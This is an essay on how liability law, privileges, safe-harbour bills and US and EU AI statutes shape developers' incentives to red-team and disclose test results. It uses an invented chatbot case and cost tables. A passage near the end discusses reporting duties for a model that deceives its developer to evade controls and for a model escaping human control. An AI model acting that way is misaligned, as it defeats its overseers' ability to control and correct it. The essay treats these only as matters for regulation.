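Mackenzie Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate for the Institute for Law and AI, proposed that Congress legally require developers to test for emergent capabilities. These are abilities that appear unexpectedly in more powerful models, including the ability to act autonomously. Arnold argued that courts may treat harm from an unexpected capability as unforeseeable and decline to hold anyone liable. Under a statute, a developer would have to run the test whether or not it could have predicted the result.

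The proposal addresses the weakness of *Borel* for new capabilities, about which nobody has published anything yet. Arnold also recommended requiring developers to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse and to monitor models after release. A government agency would update the requirements as testing methods improved. The requirements would need to be specific, because a developer told only to test for dangerous behaviour could comply by running 20 long conversations. The statement does not explain what an injured person would have to prove if a developer skipped a required test.

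Congress has been slow to act on AI. According to Axios, the main AI-specific federal law as of August 2026 concerned the publication of intimate images without consent.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), changes what an injured person has to prove about products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for physical injury and for medically recognised damage to their psychological health.

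A court will order a company to disclose its evidence only after the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The judge can then require the company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a family faced with 400 transcripts and a spreadsheet of scores.

A company that never tested may still face a presumption of defect, though not the one that applies to companies that withhold evidence. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, or that the product violated mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, and good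 test records would help.

The directive also gives a manufacturer a defence if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If 400 long conversations would have exposed the chatbot's failure, the company cannot use this defence by arguing that it ran none. The relevant period lasts as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which for a chatbot running on the company's own servers is probably as long as anyone can use it.

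*Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, by the international law firm CMS, describes how a developer could face legal trouble whether or not it tests. If red teaming shows that a tool produces harmful output when consumers use it in a reasonably foreseeable way, a court may count the developer's knowledge of this towards a finding that the tool is defective. A developer that does no red teaming may breach the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document such testing. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

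Failing to test is the greater legal risk. The directive judges a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a chatbot that encourages self-harm falls short of that even if its maker doesn't know about the problem. A red-team report makes the defect easier to prove but doesn't create it. Skipping the tests can break a separate law. A court might also presume that the product is defective if it decides that the testing rule counts as a mandatory safety requirement.

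CMS acknowledges that fear of litigation may discourage companies from keeping records of red teaming, but points out that the AI Act makes these records compulsory for the models it covers. It also warns that legal privilege may not protect these records. Developers of smaller models not subject to this requirement have more freedom to leave tests unrecorded.

### The worked example with a duty to test

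Suppose a duty to test raises the developer's chance of liability for an untested failure from 30% to 80%. Not testing would then cost the developer an expected 20% × 80% × $50 million, or $8 million. Testing followed by a full repair still costs $5 million, so testing saves an expected $3 million. The break-even chance of liability is still 50%.

If only a partial repair is possible, testing costs $15.3 million with triple damages, still more than not testing. With ordinary damages it costs $6.3 million, now less than not testing.

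| Developer's choice | Expected cost at 30% liability for an untested failure | Expected cost at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $3m | $8m |
| Test, with a full repair | $5m | $5m |
| Test, with a partial repair and triple damages | $15.3m | $15.3m |
| Test, with a partial repair and ordinary damages | $6.3m | $6.3m |

A duty to test can therefore make testing worthwhile even for failures that engineers cannot fully repair, but only if juries do not punish the developer for the failures that remain. With ordinary damages, the developer would test if its chance of liability for an untested failure exceeded 63%. The $6.3 million figure is more realistic in Europe, where punitive damages are rare.

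American courts could also reach this result by punishing ignorance more severely. At an 80% chance of liability, the partial repair would become the cheaper choice only if juries awarded triple damages in about 46% of the cases lost by a developer that hadn't tested. The narrow test in *Global-Tech* is unlikely to produce that many awards, particularly against developers that thought a serious failure was improbable.

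### Proving what a missing test would have found

The 80% figure may be too high. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose objection Ramakrishnan discusses, points out that a plaintiff must show both that the developer should have tested and that the missing test would have prevented the injury. The test would have had to reveal the failure, and the developer would then have had to fix the model or hold it back. Weil concludes that developers should face strict liability instead.

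A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to prove that a claim is more likely true than not. In the invented chatbot example, where the failure rate is 3%, a test of 20 long conversations would probably miss the problem, while a test of 23 would have just over a 50% chance of revealing it. The family's case could therefore depend on how many conversations a reasonable tester would have run. The filter also removed only ten of the twelve failures, so it might not have caught the fatal conversation. If the jury combined these probabilities, the family would have to show that a reasonable test included at least 31 long conversations, even assuming that one failure would have led the company to install the filter.

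This difficulty decided the outcome of *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1999), a California Court of Appeal case. Mildred Valentine, who had lupus, and her husband sued over her silicone breast implants. The first jury found the manufacturer negligent but could not agree on whether its negligence had harmed her. At a second trial, jurors voted nine to three that the company had been negligent in testing or inspecting the implants. They split eight to four on causation, one vote short of the nine that California requires. The trial judge entered judgment for the manufacturer, reasoning that a failure to test cannot by itself cause an injury, and the appeal court agreed.

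The scientific evidence also weakened the Valentines' case. By the second trial, more than 30 controlled studies had tested for a link between implants and systemic disease, and none had found a statistically significant risk. More testing by the manufacturer would probably have found nothing either. A family whose chatbot transcripts show the harmful messages would start with a stronger case.

Other American courts have nevertheless taken a similar approach. Bexis (2010), a defence lawyer who writes under a pen name about drug and medical device cases, lists several rulings against claims for failure to test. In one, a Tennessee court overturned a verdict over foam insulation because the jury should not have considered failure to test as a separate issue. In another, a federal judge in Pennsylvania thought that any duty to test was "logically subsumed" within claims about defective design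 or manufacture. A defence lawyer's list is likely to favour defendants, but these rulings do not rule out using a lack of testing as evidence. The family in the chatbot case could sue over the chatbot's design and use the lack of testing to show that the company had been careless.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules on causation when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company fails to give a warning, for example, many courts presume that the user would have heeded it. He also cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court said that when conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. These precedents help, but a missing test is harder to assess than a missing warning, because the court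 has to work out what the test would have found, whereas it knows roughly what the warning should have said.

AI may make that task easier. If a developer has kept the version of the model that the user talked to, the family's experts could run the missing conversations and measure how often it fails, whereas nobody can go back to 1975 and test the implants Valentine received. The experts would need a court to give them access, unless the developer had released the model for anyone to download. But a developer who releases a model that way has no logs of how people use it, so a victim may be unable to show that the model was involved, a problem Ramakrishnan notes in connection with cyberattacks.

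## The view that test results should be protected from use in court

A duty to test increases the legal risk for a developer that doesn't know how its model fails. Lawmakers can also make testing less risky by limiting what a plaintiff can do with test results. Several industries already have such rules, and since 2025 legislators have proposed related protections for AI.

Supporters of protection argue that people look harder for failures when nobody can use what they find against them. With protection, the researcher in the chatbot example could write the memo plainly, and the engineers would get the figures they need. They add that the family loses nothing, because without protection the memo would not exist.

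That last claim is true only of tests the company would otherwise have skipped. If it would have run the test anyway, protection deprives the family of evidence and makes nobody safer. This is why American courts have mostly declined to create a general audit privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member sought the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to shield routine safety reviews, concluding that companies have good reason to hold them whether or not the minutes are later disclosed. A company that wants protection therefore has to get it through its lawyers or from a statute.

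### Testing run through lawyers

Attorney-client privilege can extend to technical experts whose help a lawyer needs to give legal advice. The case usually cited for this is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which involved an accountant. The work-product doctrine also protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can obtain the factual parts of those documents only by showing that it has a substantial need for them and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

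DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes how the law firm's staff tested AI tools for some of the largest American companies, including a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and physicians. The lawyers tried to get the tools to give answers that might break laws such as those on consumer protection, privacy or the practice of medicine. The firm presents this testing as a way to find and fix legal problems, and does not claim that it keeps the results out of court.

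A company's claim that a report is protected from disclosure can fail, as Capital One's did. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers and applicants in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had Mandiant on retainer for similar work and would have needed a similar report for business reasons. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, several regulators and its accountant. A developer that routinely tests its AI models before release faces the same difficulty in protecting the results.

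A company that withholds test results as privileged generally cannot tell a jury in its own defence that those tests were thorough. OpenAI's plea of "thorough testing" in the Raine case would be hard to sustain if it refused to show the results.

### Repairs made after an accident

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a safety measure after an injury, the plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule's drafters did not want companies to put off safety measures for fear that a jury would treat them as admissions of fault. The plaintiff can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company disputes this.

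Under the rule, the company in the chatbot example could switch on its filter the day after the user's death, and the family could not use that change as proof of fault. But the rule does not cover anything done before the injury, including the engineers' work building and measuring the filter before the release. It also may not cover what a company learns afterwards. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer ran after a crash, because a test is not a repair.

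The rule's timing also suits a single accident better than a product with millions of users. Suppose the company adds the filter to its newest model after the first death but leaves an older model without it. If a user of the older model then dies, the rule doesn't protect the company in the second family's suit, because the company added the filter before that death.

California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. That reasoning is stronger for repairs than for tests, because a company that leaves a known fault in place can expect more injuries, but a company that never tested may not know it has anything to fix.

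### Audit and self-test privileges

Oregon passed the first state environmental audit privilege in 1993, and many other states followed. A typical law protects the report of a voluntary audit, in which a company checks whether it is obeying pollution rules. It does not protect the underlying facts or measurements the law requires. The company usually loses the privilege if it finds a violation and does not promptly start to correct it. Some states, with or without a privilege, offer immunity, which waives or reduces penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects.

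The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges, arguing in its 1995 audit policy that privilege "by definition, invites secrecy". The agency offered lower penalties instead. Under the current version of the policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it discloses the violation within 21 days, corrects it, generally within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. Violations that caused serious actual harm do not qualify.

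Lenders have a narrower privilege, which Congress added in 1996 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law that bans discrimination in lending. Section 1002.15 of Regulation B sets out the details. The privilege covers a self-test only if the lender designed it specifically to check compliance with the Act and it creates information that nobody could derive from the lender's loan files. The standard example is sending people posing as customers to the lender's branches to see whether staff treat them differently. Neither a government agency nor an applicant can then use the results to prove a violation of the Act.

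In return, a lender whose test shows a probable violation must take action reasonably likely to remedy the violation's cause and effects. The lender also loses the privilege if it publishes the results or uses them to defend itself. The privilege does not cover the fact that the test took place, or the test's method and scope.

A lender would probably be running a self-test of this kind if it fed a credit model thousands of invented applications that were identical except for the applicant's sex. The privilege would not cover a comparison of the model's decisions on real applicants, because that would use the lender's loan files. Rejected applicants could still seek those decisions in discovery and have their own expert look for a pattern of discrimination. A similar rule for chatbots might protect the 400 simulated conversations while leaving users' real conversations open to discovery.

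The requirement to correct what a test finds is harder to apply to AI. A factory can usually obtain a missing permit or fix a leaking valve, but the engineers in the chatbot example reduced 12 failures to 2 and could not remove the rest. If the privilege required a complete fix, it would not cover records of failures that a developer could not remove, which are the records it most fears. But accepting any improvement would protect a developer that made only a token repair. Regulation B requires action "reasonably likely" to work, which gives a court some room to set a standard between the two.

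### Confidential reporting in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation protect reports so that people elsewhere can learn from them. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of errors and near misses to specialist organisations that look for patterns across many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, plaintiffs cannot obtain those analyses or use them in court. The patient's original medical record remains available, so a hospital cannot hide what happened by sending a copy to one of these organisations.

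Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, will generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. These protections do not cover reports of accidents or crimes. Federal law also bars litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can bring its investigators' factual findings before a court in other ways.

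These arrangements would help companies learn from each other's test results, which lawyer-led testing makes harder. The invented company's finding about long conversations would be useful to other chatbot developers, and a confidential clearing house could pass it on without naming the company. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of the US Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability, mentions a safe harbour for sharing safety information among companies as an option worth examining.

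The comparison with pilots who report their mistakes has a weakness. A pilot loses little by reporting a mistake, and other crew members, the aircraft's instruments and air traffic controllers may have recorded the same event. An AI developer has much more money at stake and may hold the only evidence of a failure.

### The worked example with protected results

If the law barred any use of the developer's test results, a court would treat a failure the developer had found just like one it had never tested for. The chance of liability after a test would fall from 90% to 30%, and juries could not award triple damages for knowing disregard because they would not learn what the developer knew. If only the partial repair were available, the developer's expected cost of testing would be $3.3 million, or $1 million + 20% × ($4 million + 30% × $25 million).

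That is $12 million less than before, but still more than the $3 million the developer expects to pay if it doesn't test. If a duty to test raises the chance of liability for an untested failure to 80%, then by the same calculation the developer expects to pay $5.8 million if it tests and $8 million if it doesn't.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost at 30% liability for an untested failure | Expected cost at 80% |
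|---|---|---|
| No test | $3m | $8m |
| Test, with a partial repair and triple damages | $15.3m | $15.3m |
| Test, with a partial repair and protected results | $3.3m | $5.8m |

In this example, protection therefore works only alongside a duty to test. On its own, it removes the penalty for knowing about a failure, but the developer can still avoid paying for the test and the repair by not testing. With protection, the break-even chance of liability is 36%, compared with 63% without protection and with ordinary damages, so a fairly weak duty to test would be enough.

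The full repair costs $20 million. If a developer's knowledge of the failure no longer counted against it, leaving the failure in place would have an expected cost of only 30% × $50 million, or $15 million, so the developer would do better not to make the repair. Without protection, leaving the failure in place would have an expected cost of $135 million. An unconditional privilege can thus leave a company that has found a danger with no financial reason to remove it, which is why the environmental and lending privileges require corrective action. With that condition, the developer would make the repair if it tested, but testing would cost another $5 million, so it would again prefer not to test. An 80% chance of liability would give it a financial reason to test and make the repair, because leaving the failure in place would then have an expected cost of $40 million.

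The 80% figure also depends on the assumption that protection does not make the family's case harder to prove. If the law bars the family from using the developer's test as evidence, their experts will need access to the model to repeat the test.

### What companies did with protection

The best evidence on whether protection leads to more testing comes from pollution control. When the EPA rejected an audit privilege in 1995, it cited a Price Waterhouse survey of large and medium-sized companies from that year. The few companies that did not audit generally saw no need to, and concern about confidentiality ranked among their least important reasons. Auditing had also spread rapidly over the previous decade without a privilege. The survey records only what companies said about their motives, and the EPA cited it to defend its own position, but it is some evidence against the claim that companies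 avoid audits because they fear disclosure.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Pressure and protection both mattered, as in the worked example. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) similarly found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose hazardous-waste violations. Those that disclosed then faced fewer inspections, and Stafford warned that a company might report a violation to keep inspectors away.

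A later paper by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that reported violations and committed to self-policing then improved their compliance and environmental performance. This counts against the suspicion that most were gaming the system. But companies that volunteer may differ from the rest in ways researchers cannot fully measure.

All three papers concern companies that report violations to a regulator in exchange for lower penalties. None shows that keeping results from injured people makes a company test more. Inspectors could also visit these companies and find the same violations, whereas a developer that skips a test of long conversations has less reason to expect an inspector to run it.

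Data breaches provide more direct evidence about testing run through lawyers, and it is discouraging. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. It found that after a breach, a company's lawyers often took charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential. They told investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defences and restricted their direct contact with its staff. They also preferred investigators who did not already know the company's systems. They limited who inside the company could read the conclusions, and some asked for no written report.

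Each of these habits makes sense after the Capital One ruling. A judge can't point to an existing business relationship with a new investigator, and a report that few people read looks more like legal advice. But the engineers who have to prevent the next breach no longer get the recommendations.

The interviews cannot show how often lawyers do this or how many later breaches result. They also concern investigations after an attack, when a lawsuit is likely, so lawyers may interfere less with routine tests before a release. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods would protect the findings of breach investigations whether or not a lawyer was involved, and require companies to disclose specified technical facts in return. A company could then let its investigators write a full report and give it to the engineers.

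### Limited liability in return for published documents

Safe-harbour bills would limit a developer's liability if it publishes some of its findings, unlike proposals that would keep the findings hidden.

The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour and a model card describing the product's limitations and how it was evaluated. It could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes.

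In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis said her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". The family in the chatbot example could still sue, because the user used the chatbot directly rather than through a professional. A developer that acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct would also lose the immunity.

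Two of the bill's conditions depend on what the developer knows. The developer must document known failure modes, and it must update its documents within 30 days of discovering a new and material one. If it misses that deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses immunity for that harm. A developer that does not look for failures never triggers the deadline. The model card gives developers some reason to test, since it must describe their evaluation methods at least as rigorously as competitors describe theirs, and a thin testing programme might look bad. But the bill sets no minimum amount of testing. It was due to take effect in December 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

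The Illinois General Assembly considered a much broader shield from liability for much larger disasters in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). The bill covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers of the largest models would not be liable for such harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. In exchange, they would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a summary of their test results.

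The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of testing procedures chosen by the developer. The developer could redact proprietary information without the written justification that the RISE Act requires. It could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. A developer could therefore have benefited from not finding out whether the new model was different, although a court could have relied on the word "reasonably" to question a convenient assumption.

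The exception for recklessness, both in this shield and in the RISE Act, would make it easier for a developer with few test results to keep its immunity than for one that had tested thoroughly and released the model with residual failures. Liability for what a developer should have known gives it a reason to test, and the shield removes most of that liability. It keeps liability for what the developer did know, which discourages testing.

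Critics objected mainly to how little the bill demanded. Law professor Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior said that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI supported it, saying that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

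OpenAI then changed its position. In May 2026, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the liability safe harbour, according to written testimony obtained by Transformer (*Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would contribute to consistent national standards, and had said nothing about that provision. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as failed. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires safety reports and independent audits from large developers.

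Under Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the state attorney general would license independent organisations to verify that AI systems keep particular risks to an acceptable level. Developers could choose whether to seek verification. If a verified system later injured someone through one of those risks, a court would presume that the developer was not liable, and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence to overcome the presumption. Ramakrishnan's stronger proposal would instead require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

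Two features of the Ohio bill address the weaknesses of a self-written protocol. Each verifier must state in its plan which risks and incidents developers have to report to it, including risks they detected before verification, and must withdraw its approval from a developer that fails to make ordered repairs. The attorney general must generally revoke a verifier's licence if a system it approved causes a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. A verifier therefore has a reason to look for failures even if the developer would prefer not to. The public would see only aggregated results and redacted reports. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Technology and Innovation committee on 4 February 2026.

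Other states have moved more cautiously. California's SB 813, which also offered legal protection in return for certification, stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In April 2026, Virginia passed a law that only orders a study of independent verification, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the approach. Connecticut's legislature later approved a voluntary pilot programme.

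Connecticut has also adopted a defence that resembles the EPA's bargain. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a company that breaks the state's new AI law can defend itself if it discovered the violation through red teaming, cured it within 60 days, notified the attorney general and followed a recognised risk-management framework. This defence rewards developers for looking for failures, which neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 did. However, it covers only violations of that law, so a developer facing a negligence claim over a death could not count on it. A developer whose model still fails sometimes might also struggle to show that it had cured the violation. Colorado's AI Act contained a similar defence for violations found through red teaming, but the state replaced that law in May 2026.

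### What injured people lose

People harmed by AI already have trouble getting evidence. NTIA notes that they may not be able to prove an AI system caused the harm, or even realise one was involved. It adds that audits and other test records can help them decide whether to sue. Some commenters on its inquiry doubted that AI companies should have safe harbours at all, but safe harbours for outside researchers who test other companies' models drew more support.

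If the law had protected Ford's crash tests unconditionally in *Grimshaw*, the jury would not have learned what the company knew, and Ford would probably have escaped punitive damages. If the privilege had required corrective action, Ford would have lost it because the company put off the repairs.

Supporters can reply that a privilege would cover only the company's analysis. Plaintiffs could still use other evidence, including the user's conversation and, unless the statute also barred it, the engineers' testimony. Lawmakers could also add an exception like the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege.

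The stronger reply is that protection prevents some injuries. In the worked example with an 80% chance of liability, a developer that did not test would cause an expected $10 million of harm and pay $8 million of it, leaving $2 million uncompensated. If protection led it to test and make the partial repair, expected harm would fall to $5 million and the developer would pay $4 million, leaving $1 million uncompensated. Victims would recover 80% of their expected losses in both cases.

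If the developer would have run the test anyway, however, protecting the results leaves victims worse off. If the results could be used in evidence and ordinary damages applied, the developer would pay $4.5 million of the $5 million of harm that remained after the repair. If the results were protected and the chance of liability were 30%, it would pay $1.5 million. Victims would receive $3 million less, with no improvement in safety.

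A legislature would therefore want to protect only the tests that companies would otherwise skip, and existing privileges attempt this by covering only voluntary tests. Regulation B excludes data that a lender must collect by law. But protection worked in the example only when combined with a duty to test, and a test that a statute specifically requires is no longer voluntary. Protection and a duty to test can coexist if the duty is the general one to take reasonable care, which leaves the developer to decide what to test. As lawmakers specify the tests more precisely, an audit privilege has less voluntary testing to encourage.

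## The view that testing and disclosure should be compulsory

An audit privilege encourages companies to test their models but leaves testing optional. Supporters of compulsory testing would instead require every large developer to test its models and report the results, so that no company could gain by knowing less than its competitors.

In the worked example, the developer that skipped its test saved the cost of the test and the repair and had no damaging record. If every developer had to run the test, none could legally save money this way. A month's delay would also do less damage to a company's position if its rivals had to wait too. A missing record, which can protect a company now, would become evidence that it had broken the law.

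California's legislature gave a related reason for its law on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation would also help responsible developers by reducing their liability. It cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce liability. It also cites a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which described "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The overlooking went on despite formal compliance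 procedures, which is also a warning to supporters of mandates that a company can follow every required procedure and still avoid looking where it expects trouble.

A mandate also would not remove the liability. Every developer would have a document like the chatbot researcher's memo and could face punitive damages for ignoring it.

### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

If the law requires sellers to publish their test results but does not require them to test, they can avoid publishing anything by not testing.

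Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the paradoxical conclusion that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". To see why, suppose testing is free, buyers know this, and sellers may keep their results to themselves. Sellers with the best results publish them. Buyers then think worse of everyone who is silent, so sellers with fairly good results publish too, and this continues until only those with the worst results stay silent. A seller cannot escape suspicion by claiming it never tested, because buyers would not believe it.

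If sellers must publish any test results they have, buyers assume that a law-abiding seller who publishes nothing has not tested its product and is not hiding bad results. They treat the product as average, so the seller can safely avoid testing.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) extended the analysis to tests that cost money, and cost some firms more than others. The following figures are illustrative. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its seller makes $25 million if buyers know it is safe, $9 million if they know it is dangerous, and $16 million if they know only that the odds are even. Testing costs half of all sellers $3 million and the other half $10 million.

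Suppose first that sellers must publish any test results. A seller that tests makes $25 million half the time and $9 million the other half. That averages $17 million, or $14 million after paying $3 million for the test. A seller that doesn't test makes $16 million, so nobody tests.

Now suppose that sellers may stay silent, and that those with the cheaper test use it. Of every four sellers, two do not test, one finds its product safe and announces it, and one finds its product dangerous and says nothing. Buyers cannot tell the three silent sellers apart. On average two of those three products are dangerous, so buyers are warier than before and a silent seller makes about $13.4 million. A seller that tests makes either $25 million or $13.4 million, which averages $16.2 million after paying $3 million for the test. Testing is now the better choice for these sellers, though still not for those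 that would pay $10 million.

| Seller's choice | Expected profit if it must publish | Expected profit if it may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Test for $3m | $14m | $16.2m |
| No test | $16m | $13.4m |

Sellers have more reason to test when they are free to withhold the results. A seller with bad results can stay silent, and buyers can't tell it apart from sellers that haven't tested. Not testing also becomes less attractive, because buyers suspect any silent seller of hiding something.

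More testing doesn't necessarily help buyers. One seller in four now knows its product is dangerous and sells it without a warning. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

The model leaves out two features of AI testing that have opposite effects on the incentive to test. It assumes that firms choose their precautions before they learn the test results, so the results affect only what buyers do. An AI developer can also use the results to repair its system, which gives it a reason to test even if it has to publish them. The model also assumes that under negligence law firms always take proper care and are therefore never liable, so a published result never helps a plaintiff. If publication does help plaintiffs, a duty to publish discourages testing more than the model predicts. Under strict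 liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect in the model, because buyers expect full compensation and do not care about the risk.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they learn. But regulators know too little to regulate investigation well.

### What four laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, which is already in force, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The European Union's AI Act sets its own duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

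| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025 for these models |
| Testing | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework, and an auditor checks | Law requires evaluation and adversarial testing |
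| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The state laws mainly require developers to describe their tests. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. None of the three laws lists the tests to run or sets a pass mark. But the developer must follow its own framework, so any test it promises there becomes compulsory.

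Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act required more of developers than the final law does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the bill originally required outside auditors and that lawmakers removed this requirement. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The governor negotiated an amendment, which was signed in March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the final text omits this requirement too.

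The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, including red teaming. They must give the results to the EU's AI Office if it asks, but the Act does not require them to publish the results. The American states require publication without specifying the tests. On Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the American approach is more likely to discourage developers from looking for problems.

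The state laws also cover a narrow set of dangers. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, and the plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

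The invented chatbot harms one person at a time, so its maker could comply with all three state laws without testing it on conversations about self-harm or reporting the user's death. The AI Act classifies any incident that leads directly or indirectly to a person's death as serious. If the chatbot's underlying model posed systemic risk, the model's developer would have to report the death to the AI Office once it had reason to link the death to the model.

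#### Reporting deadlines

California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that injures someone. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns facts that would make it reasonable to believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The AI Act sets no number of days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models allows, for example, ten days for an initial report on a death.

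Each state reporting deadline depends on what the developer has learned, so a company that monitors its models poorly will report fewer incidents. A developer must normally report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. However, the duty does not apply if the deception appears in a test designed to provoke it. This exception removes one reason to avoid looking for deceptive behaviour, because researchers can test for it without creating an incident that the company must report.

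Developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. These are due every three months by default, although in California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule.

#### False statements and omissions

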